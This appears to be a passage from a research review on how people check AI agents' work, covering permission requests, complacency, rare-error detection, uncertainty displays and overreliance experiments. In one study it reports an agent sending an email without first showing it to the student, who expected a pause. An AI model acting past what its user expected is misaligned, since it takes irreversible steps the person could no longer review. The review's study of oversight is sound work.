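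| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 2.85 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 4.65 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 2.50 | 3.65 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 2.55 | 3.15 | 3.85 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | High | 2.40 | 3.35 | 3.80 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause before sending it. Yet how much the students wanted to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks.

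These two findings are consistent, because checking an email is useful only before it goes out. The file for the graded assignment had the highest stakes, but the agent only named it, and the student could still check it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to be asked. They don't single out irreversibility as the cause, because the email, unlike the other tasks, was also visible to another person.

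The study found no significant difference in how much people wanted to check, but this is weak evidence that no difference existed. The averages ranged from 3.15 to 3.80, individual ratings varied widely, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The documents were invented and the email account was a test account, so nobody's grade or reputation was at risk.

Software practitioners say they look harder at risky actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 70% said they watch the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully in general, and 34% said they had become less careful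 over time. Participants in a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), seem to have been less careful. Only 3 of the 16 said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

Practitioners often use a quick cue to decide how carefully to read a request. Nearly a third of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey look at which file the request names, and a quarter look at the command or title. One interviewee became alert when an agent that was supposed to be confined to a small area asked to delete the computer's main drive. Quick cues work when the danger is that obvious, but they fail with a command such as "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

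People may also ask to be consulted about an action and then not look at it carefully. In another group in Yan's experiment, 35 people first chose "always allow", "ask me" or "never allow" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" 81% of the time, and 29 of the 35 chose it for deletion. When the assistant then asked those 29 people whether it could permanently delete the old timesheet, 17 approved. Overall, people in this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Some of that gap may be because people who had chosen "never allow" were not asked.

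## Does checking follow how often the system is wrong?

Most permission requests are harmless, so someone who has read 50 of them has some reason to read the next one less carefully. Under the models of checking, less checking is worthwhile when the agent is wrong less often. To check in this way, people have to notice how often the system fails and adjust their checking to match. Experiments suggest that they adjust too little and that failures are hard to count.

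### Steady failures and changing ones

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the instruments and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied.

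An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability the system caught 14 and left two for the participant, and at low reliability it caught nine and left seven. Participants knew that the system was not completely reliable. After the fourth block, people with the changing system caught more than 80% of its failures, while people with the steady system stayed at a low level. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, so the number of failures can't explain the difference.

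Among people whose system had constant reliability, those who faced seven failures per block caught about the same share of them as those who faced two. If each failure does the same damage, the first group had three and a half times as much to gain from watching. Parasuraman and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising. It suggests that people responded much more to changes in reliability than to its level, although a sample of 24 people across four arrangements is too small to rule out a moderate effect of the level. Even the better system missed one malfunction in eight, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people watch a system that fails once in a thousand times.

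People with the steady system steered and managed fuel no better than the others, so they could apparently have caught more failures without doing much worse at those tasks. The competing tasks still mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to watch the instruments, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

The researchers suggest that people form an early opinion of a system that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. Another possible explanation is that participants couldn't tell how often their system failed. A malfunction corrected itself if nobody caught it within ten seconds, and participants got feedback only when they responded correctly. Someone who caught two failures out of seven had therefore seen as many failures as someone who caught two out of two, so the first person's system may not have looked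 worse, even though it was much worse.

### Relying too little on a good aid

People can also respond too weakly to reliability by trusting a good system too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task, deciding whether a signal was present when the evidence was unclear, both with and without a diagnostic aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between participants. Participants did worse throughout than they would have with the best possible use of the aid's advice, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

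People can fall short of the best result by relying on an aid too much or too little. The study attributes the shortfall to *disuse*, meaning too little reliance, because people did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or as their own task became harder. To see why this becomes harmful, suppose that whenever a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, the person overrules the aid half the time.

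| Person right alone | Aid right | Right if the person overrules it in half of disagreements | Right if the person always follows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 75% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 95% |
| 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |

The habit is the same in every row, but the resulting loss is 2.5 percentage points with the mediocre aid, 12.5 with the good one, and 17.5 when the task is also harder. The person does better with a good aid than with a mediocre one, but misses more of the benefit it could provide.

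Someone who overrules a good aid may have looked at the evidence carefully but then given too much weight to their own weak opinion, like the fact-checkers who were too sure of their own research. In the flight simulation, people were busy with other tasks and didn't look enough. In both cases, the aid's reliability changed more than people's behaviour did.

### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

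In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

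The low-prevalence effect also occurs in people whose jobs involve searching. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained security officers (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*), and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists and for drivers watching for hazards.

People who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, and they may also demand stronger evidence before they report one. The second change is a stricter *criterion*, the threshold for reporting a target, and is distinct from a change in *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations,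 a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true average shift may be lower, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the team could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If errors are rare, a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm. Let p be the chance of an error, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. A person should flag an output when what they see is more likely in a wrong output than in a sound one by a factor of at least

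(1 − p)F / (pM).

Suppose that the warning signs in wrong outputs are stronger than those in sound ones by two standard deviations on average, and that they vary along a bell curve. The best threshold then gives these results:

| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Share of errors missed | Share of sound outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
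| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% |

Someone who considers a miss no worse than a false alarm should miss nine in ten rare errors, so a miss rate of 30% doesn't by itself show carelessness. It becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Ines's database changes are wrong only 1% of the time, but a mistake costs her $50,000, so she should be quick to suspect an error. If a $50 second opinion would settle the matter, she should ask for one unless what she sees is more than ten times as likely in a sound change as in a faulty one.

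The frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the overall rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them on 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the pattern suggests that a person reviewing an agent's work might catch a wrong date format that appears every day and overlook a dropped customer record that occurs twice a year.

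Lapses of attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Other misses happen when people who have pressed the "nothing here" key many times in a row press it again by mistake. In some experiments, people no longer missed rare targets more often when they could take back their last answer, but with realistic luggage images they still did. Someone clicking "approve" on a long series of requests could make the same mistake, and may be unable to undo it if the agent acts at once.

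### What rewards and feedback change

According to the formula, a higher cost of missing an error should make up for its rarity. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, tested this by varying how often a target appeared and how much people gained or lost by finding or missing it. Detection fell as targets became rarer, but higher rewards for finding them restored it. A model in which people maximise their perceived reward predicted their behaviour at every combination of frequency and reward. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise found that rewards reduce this drop in detection when people search for several targets. In experiments with AI advice, by contrast, people responded only slightly to money. One reason may be that looking harder at a picture can reveal a hidden object, whereas rereading a hotel review didn't help participants recognise a fake.

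Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to get a similar improvement without paying people for it. In their first experiment, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, one group read invented figures saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A third group, which read that it was missing only about 16.5%, performed like the group without feedback.

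In the second experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error did not reduce misses and still increased false alarms. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people find a letter among other letters but not a cancer in a mammogram. In the last experiment, people missed fewer cancers when the instructions emphasised the medical importance of the task. Reminding people why errors matter may therefore help even if they already know the task is serious. However, these were short sessions with volunteers, and the novelty might wear off.

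Accurate feedback can worsen the effect of rare targets on checking. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right was associated with a criterion shift about one standard deviation larger, though the interval ran from almost no difference to nearly two standard deviations. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Most users of agents get no such confirmation, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction, counting borderline cases as targets when real ones become scarce. A reviewer whose agent has improved might similarly start flagging trivial problems.

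In some experiments, people detected rare targets better when researchers added more targets to the search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven measures that Wolfe and others tested in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. It reports that detection improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that false alarms also rose. Kunar and colleagues, however, count a second searcher among the measures that work. In the probe-trial experiments, researchers scattered known targets among the ordinary items and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced the low-prevalence effect, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people later had to find. Similarly, planting wrong dates in an agent's drafts might help a reviewer catch wrong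 dates but not missing records.

### How many outputs does it take to learn an error rate?

Participants in these experiments saw hundreds of items in about an hour. Someone using an agent for real work sees far fewer items of any one kind, and a low error rate produces long runs without an error. If each output independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n outputs contain no error is (1 − p)^n.

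| True error rate | Chance that 30 outputs contain no error | Chance that 60 outputs contain no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 74% | 55% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% |

An agent that is wrong 2% of the time will produce 30 correct outputs in a row more often than not. After 60 correct outputs, a person can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5% (three divided by 60, as before). In the earlier $1,000 example, they still couldn't determine from this whether to check for 11.5 minutes or not at all.

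People learn more about how often a system is wrong when they see errors than when they see none, but rare errors take a long time to accumulate. Experiments on target detection suggest that people need to see roughly the same number of targets to learn how common they are, whatever the rate. If Ines needed to see ten errors, she would have them after about 33 internal notes, 100 client tables or 1,000 database changes. She would therefore learn slowest about database changes, where a mistake costs her $50,000, and fastest about internal notes, where it costs $10.

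These calculations assume that she recognises every error. She remembers any error she misses as a success, so the error rate she observes is the true rate multiplied by her probability of detecting an error. If her checks catch half of the errors, finding none in 60 outputs is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

This could be how Ines came to believe that 2% of client tables are wrong when the true figure is 10%. If she only glances at each table and catches one error in five, she will find two wrong tables in every hundred, as she expects. If she spent the 36 minutes that even her mistaken estimate justifies, she would catch 70% of the errors, find seven wrong tables in every hundred and realise that her estimate was too low. Someone who checks less as the agent seems to improve may find fewer errors only because they are checking less, which can make the agent seem to improve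 further. A client's complaint will correct that impression, but some errors are never reported to the person who missed them.

Ines also can't assume that the error rate stays the same. Suppose she gets 20 client tables a month and the provider replaces the underlying model every three months. By the time she has 60 tables from one version, the next version arrives. Her old record is still useful, since the new version may behave much like the previous one, but it no longer supports the 5% bound. The new version may also be better on average but worse at reading scanned reports, and she would take a long time to notice that from her overall count.

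She could instead rely on a published error rate, if one exists for work like hers. This would save her the wait, but she may not act on it as she would on her own experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that, when accuracy is critical, expectations from experience affect people's searches differently from expectations from instructions.

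### Do people who have more trouble with AI check more?

In the *Alignment Debt* survey, 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria reported the problems they had with AI tools and the sources they used to verify answers. Almost 85% said they checked answers against an outside source. The share was 91.5% among people who had reported wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 80.8% among those who had not. Problems with language and culture or with writing prompts made no significant difference. People with slow or weak internet connections were somewhat less likely to report checking (80.7% against 87.2%), perhaps because poor connections make checking harder, but that difference could be due to chance.

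People who reported more kinds of problem named more sources on average, but the rank correlation was weak (0.147). The average rose from 1.5 sources for people with one kind of problem to 1.95 for those with three. It was 3.5 for people with all four kinds, but there were only six of them. The typical person in each of the three larger groups named only one source.

These answers fit the idea that people check more when they expect more errors, but they are poor evidence of how closely checking follows the error rate. Respondents reported whether they verify, not how often or how well. Only 9.2% complained of wrong answers, while 19.0% complained that the tools don't show their sources or reasoning, which is a reason to check other sources even if the answer is right. Respondents who tend to tick many boxes may have done so in both lists, which would produce a correlation by itself. The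 researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, and 95% of respondents were under 35, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

The survey also recorded problems and checking at the same time, so it can't show which came first. People may start looking things up after getting wrong answers, but those who look things up also find more of them. Someone who accepts whatever the tool produces may report few errors even if it made many.

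## Can people tell which tasks and outputs are likely to be wrong?

Even if Ines knows the correct average error rate for her client tables, she may not know how long to check each one, because the errors may cluster. Suppose one table in five comes from scanned reports and the agent gets 42% of those wrong, compared with 2% of the tables it copies from spreadsheets. The average error rate is then 10%. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, the exponential model of checking implies that she should spend 84 minutes on every table. If she can, she should spend 128 minutes on each table from a scan and 36 on each one from a spreadsheet, an average of 54. The expected loss from missed errors is the same in both cases, because the best amount of checking leaves an expected loss of c/α whatever the error rate. Knowing where each table came from therefore saves her an average of half an hour per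 table.

A misleading cue is worse than no cue. If Ines thought the spreadsheet tables were riskier and swapped the two checking times, each table would cost her about $236 in time and missed errors, compared with $114 if she checked them all alike. So she needs a cue that she can notice before she checks and that is correlated with actual errors.

### After a visible failure

An obvious failure is the clearest sign that an agent needs watching. In their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, one task had correct code, one had code with a silent defect, and one had code that failed the supplied checks, with a comment pointing out the problem.

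Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, and they were almost as confident when they had not fixed a defect as when they had. Their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 with the defect fixed and 4.12 with it unfixed in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

Visible failures may have briefly helped participants fix silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one piece of correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure revives people's scrutiny and that a single success can be enough to weaken it again. Similarly, one person they interviewed before the experiment said that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, and that this "snapped me out of it".

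These numbers are too small to carry much weight. The 11 cases came from six people and the 24 from twelve, and some defects were far easier to find than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, but it doesn't fit the explanation very well. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If scrutiny rose after a failure and then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more relaxed than if nothing had gone wrong, but it is at least as likely that those six people were unlucky or weaker at the tasks. Taking all the cases after a visible failure together, participants fixed 40%, so the failures made no overall difference. (The published counts are also off by one, since 12 and 1 make 13 fixes and the 40% implies 14. In a group of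 11, one case can double the rate.)

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. They went beyond the supplied checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but their checks were better aimed in the second. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 42% of cases in the first round and 57% in the second, and recognised the defect in 31% and then 54%. One participant who had failed a task concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

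That participant had learned what kind of error to look for, which is more useful than general suspicion. But everyone got the same feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice. The lesson may not transfer to ordinary work either, because part of it was to expect traps from the experimenters.

The time people spent on a case can't tell us whether they sensed that something was wrong. Cases with a fix took almost twice as long as the others, but part of that may be time spent on repairs. People may also have kept looking because they were suspicious, or found more because they happened to look for longer. Only suspicion would mean they had responded to a cue. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when each participant first became suspicious and when they recognised the defect. Total time isn't enough because it includes everything that came afterwards.

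### Displays that show where the AI is unsure

An AI system can also express uncertainty about its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 Americans who did not have medical jobs. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. With each question, they saw an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

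A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty, and another quarter saw one score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into claims for and against, each with its own score, and a fourth saw red shading on words the model had generated with less confidence. After each question, participants reported what they had based their answer on.

| What people saw | Used their own search (AI right → AI wrong) | Used the AI's links (AI right → AI wrong) |
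| --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 48% → 57% | 54% → 48% |
| One score for the answer | 38% → 53% | 65% → 51% |
| A score for each claim | 29% → 39% | 44% → 39% |
| Shaded words | 45% → 55% | 55% → 59% |

People in all four groups reported searching more when the AI was wrong. The difference was statistically significant for people who saw one score for the whole answer, but not for those who saw shaded words or no uncertainty information. However, in three of the four groups, people used the links less when the AI was wrong.

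The diagram with a score for each claim reduced checking. According to the interaction logs, people who saw it searched the web for 25% of questions and opened links for 32%, compared with 34% and 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a risk, because people seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up.

Their data can also be read more favorably to the diagram. People who saw it searched for 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. People who saw no uncertainty also searched for 34% of questions overall, so most of the searches that the diagram group skipped were on answers that were right. (Link clicks also fell more when the AI was right, but the published figures for them don't agree with each other.) Both groups accepted 52% of the wrong answers and got about 65% of the questions right. By these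 measures, the diagram saved people some effort and did little harm. It is worrying, though, that people who saw the diagram said they had relied on the AI's answer in 71% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 51% for people who saw no uncertainty.

It isn't clear that the scores guided people. Models tend to overstate their certainty, and some participants complained that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. Others became suspicious because a link was broken. Each question also had only one prepared answer, so the AI was always wrong on the same four questions, and people may have searched more on those for other reasons.

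People who saw uncertain words shaded searched about as much as people who were shown no uncertainty, but they agreed with the AI more often (73% compared with 67%). The shading marks words in which the model had low confidence. A model may have low confidence in a word only because a synonym would fit equally well, yet have high confidence in a false dosage. Readers could then take the unshaded dosage as confirmed. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

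None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right, no better than guessing. As with the hotel reviews, people gain little from knowing that an answer needs checking if they can't check it well.

People may also react to a display without taking in what it means. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which highlighting the AI's confidence lowered people's trust in an answer, whether that confidence was high or low. By contrast, the fact-checkers in Agarwal's study put in less effort where the AI was confident, and the researchers had made sure that its stated confidence was accurate. According to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, Steyvers and others similarly found that people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones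 when the confidence it expressed matched its accuracy.

### Do wrong answers look wrong?

Without a display, people have to judge from the answer itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) removed most of the clues that might have helped people do this. They gave 199 participants six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, with a chatbot's answer to each. They randomly chose which three answers would be wrong, so the same question came with a right answer for some participants and a wrong one for others. The two versions matched in structure, and the links worked in both. A browser extension recorded every page that participants opened.

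Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. They may still have cared about errors, because the matched answers gave them almost no clues about which ones were wrong. When wrong answers read just like right ones, people can't check the wrong ones more often unless they already know something about the subject.

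Yazan and colleagues say that the people who always checked wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, which seems unfair. The researchers had written most of the questions themselves, looking for ones that chatbots tend to get wrong, and the chatbot in the experiment was wrong half the time, so someone who cared about the answers had good reason to check them all.

Half of the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral chatbot did, even though the tone carried no information about accuracy.

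In another experiment, people did respond to false content. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once to estimate how much each affects people's choices. The answers differed in accuracy, topic, cited sources and whether they carried a warning to verify. Accuracy and topic affected which answers people chose to verify. Warnings and sources did not make people more likely to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.

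People were also more inclined to verify answers they already doubted. This may explain why accuracy mattered here but not in Yazan's experiment. Someone who has followed an election may notice that a claim about it sounds odd, but few people know enough about forest area per person to notice a wrong figure. However, participants only said what they would verify, and the study didn't record whether they would actually do it.

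It makes sense to check an answer less carefully when it cites a respected source, if such answers are wrong less often. But in AI-generated answers, a respected source is a weaker sign of accuracy than it used to be, because an AI system can cite a good source for a claim it doesn't support. Readers would have to open the link to find out, and they are less likely to do so when they recognize the source as a respected one.

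### Error-prone subjects and important ones

People could decide what to check by type of content instead of judging each answer, for example by checking all dates or all legal references. Blanchard and colleagues call this category-based skepticism. Their examples include numbers, policy terms, medical guidance and citations, which might be more error-prone or higher-stakes than other content.

A job with higher stakes can be less likely to contain errors. Ines's database changes are wrong less often than her client tables, but she thinks they are wrong more often. One would expect this mistake from someone who judges the chance of error by how alarming a job sounds. If she then checked the database changes more carefully, she would seem to be responding to the error rate when she was really responding to the stakes.

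None of the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review varied the category of content, so they cannot show whether the subject itself affects how carefully people check. Studies of medical answers, for instance, used only medical questions. If people checked those answers carefully, the reason could be the subject, the difficulty of the questions or the experimental setting. Knor and colleagues varied the topic, but only within questions about the same elections, and a topic's relevance to the participant had no consistent effect.

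When people describe how they check AI's work, they mostly talk about importance, as Salerno's software practitioners and Dissanayake's interviewees did. Some of Villavicencio's participants mentioned errors, but as a general reason to distrust AI. So there is fair evidence that people intend to check important subjects more carefully, but hardly any on whether they check the more error-prone of two equally important subjects more carefully.

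An experiment could test whether people check according to the stakes, the error rate or both by giving them important and trivial tasks, some of each that the agent does reliably and some that it often gets wrong. People who respond only to the stakes would check the important tasks more, whatever the error rate. People who also respond to the error rate would check the error-prone trivial tasks more than the reliable trivial ones.

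### Hard for the person or hard for the AI

People tend to rely on AI more when a decision is hard, even though they might expect it to make more mistakes on hard problems, as most people do. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system's prediction appeared above each biography. The system was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that counted, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback.

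The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five professions. If 60% agree, it is 0.5. The biographies the AI got wrong had scores from 0.10 to 0.66.

Participants were more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions on harder cases. By the main estimate, each increase of 0.1 in the difficulty score nearly doubled the odds that they would. They didn't seem to notice that they were agreeing more. Among the 91 who answered a final survey, those looking back on hard cases reported giving the AI's prediction about as much thought as those looking back on easy ones.

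The AI did not cause all of this rise. At a score of 0.10, 92% of people chose the same answer unaided, so hardly anyone would have picked the AI's wrong answer without its help. At 0.66, fewer than half chose the same answer, and some of the rest would have picked the AI's wrong answer anyway. But Zhang and colleagues found that the AI made people more likely to choose its wrong answers at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, where people could see the right one.

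Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the prediction most. On easy biographies, people with these highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people without them, but the advantage disappeared as difficulty rose, probably because people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they have some idea of the right answer. Even the benefit on easy biographies is uncertain, because the highlights made no significant difference at any level of difficulty when the researchers compared each group with people's unaided answers.

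Relying on the AI more in hard cases can be reasonable. Someone who would be right half the time alone does better by following an AI that is right 74% of the time. Hard cases also take longer to check, and in the exponential model, the best amount of time to spend checking can either rise or fall to zero when checking is slower. But the 74% is an average over all the biographies, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the AI's accuracy by difficulty. If the AI also does worse on the biographies that people find hard, people may gain nothing by following it on those.

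Earlier experiments suggest that people's sense of how hard a task is can mislead them about where an AI will make mistakes. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied more on an AI system for cases unlike its training data, because they expected to do badly on those cases themselves. Models tend to do badly on them too, so people trusted the AI more where it was likely to be less accurate. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought an AI was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy cases than when it made them on hard ones. An agent that has stopped making obvious mistakes could therefore seem better than it is, because its users don't recognise the mistakes that remain.

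People may put at least as much effort into hard cases as into easy ones. Cao and Huang (2022) found that participants looked at the AI's recommendation for longer when the task was harder, but didn't agree with it more often. Someone who accepts a wrong answer to a hard question may have tried to check it and failed.

### Telling people where the AI fails

Companies could tell people where an AI system tends to go wrong, but most give only a general warning. In one of the trials that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. This is roughly what the models of checking would predict, because a warning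 that applies equally to every answer gives people no reason to check some answers more carefully than others.

Specific descriptions of where an AI system fails seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who told people which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. In all three domains they tested, people became better at catching the AI's errors and deciding when to rely on it. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but say the evidence is limited. The approach also requires someone to have measured where the system fails.

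Blanchard and colleagues' review cites research by Farquhar and others showing that language models' invented answers cluster near the limits of what the models know. These limits are hard to identify, even for people who know their subject. A field experiment with management consultants, also cited in the review, suggests that experts may struggle to recognise the tasks that AI handles poorly.

A description of an AI system's weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. Yazan and colleagues first planned to use questions from a public collection where people had marked both of two AI answers as bad. They found that newer models could answer most of these questions correctly, and kept only one. A user who relied on the old list of weaknesses would mostly have checked answers that were now correct.

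### Comparing beliefs with measured error rates

To find out whether people can spot error-prone work, researchers need to compare how often people think the AI is wrong with how often it is wrong on the same kinds of task. For single answers, they have something close to this. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who weren't shown any uncertainty information rated their confidence in the AI's answer at 4.2 out of 5 when it was right and 2.8 when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But they gave these ratings after they'd had the chance to look things up, and the decision to check depends on what people suspect beforehand.

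Yazan and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, which is closer to asking how likely they thought an error was. Participants again answered afterwards, and wrong answers were assigned at random, so no question was more error-prone than another within the experiment. Comparing participants' judgments of difficulty with the chatbot's natural error rate on each question would have shown whether those judgments were accurate.

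None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed varied the category of work, so none compared the error rates people expect with the actual rates across categories. Researchers could easily make this comparison for an agent like Ines's. They could ask users how many outputs in a hundred they expect to be wrong for each of a dozen kinds of job, and separately how much harm an error would do. Specialists would then check a random sample of each kind. If users' expected error rates rose with the harm but were only weakly related to the rates specialists found, as in Ines's case, a list of measured error rates would help users more than a reminder to be careful.

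## Why do people with much to lose still skip checks?

Even with a list of measured error rates to show her where to look, Ines might skip a check. It could take too long, forty other outputs could be waiting, or she could assume that a colleague will do it. Experimenters have varied how much effort checking takes and how responsible people feel, and one software company's records show how code review changed as the volume of work grew. Lawyers who cite invented cases are harder to explain, because they have a lot to lose and can look up a case in minutes.

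### Mazes with the route drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people that varied how much work a check took. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Some participants saw only the suggestion, so they had to solve the maze themselves to check it. Others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

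Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how much other changes reduced this overreliance.

| Change | Maze size | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
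| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, with bonuses | 50 × 50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

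The estimates appear to be in log odds. If so, a reduction of 0.93 would take overreliance from 50% to 28%, and a reduction of 2.47 would take it from 50% to 8%.

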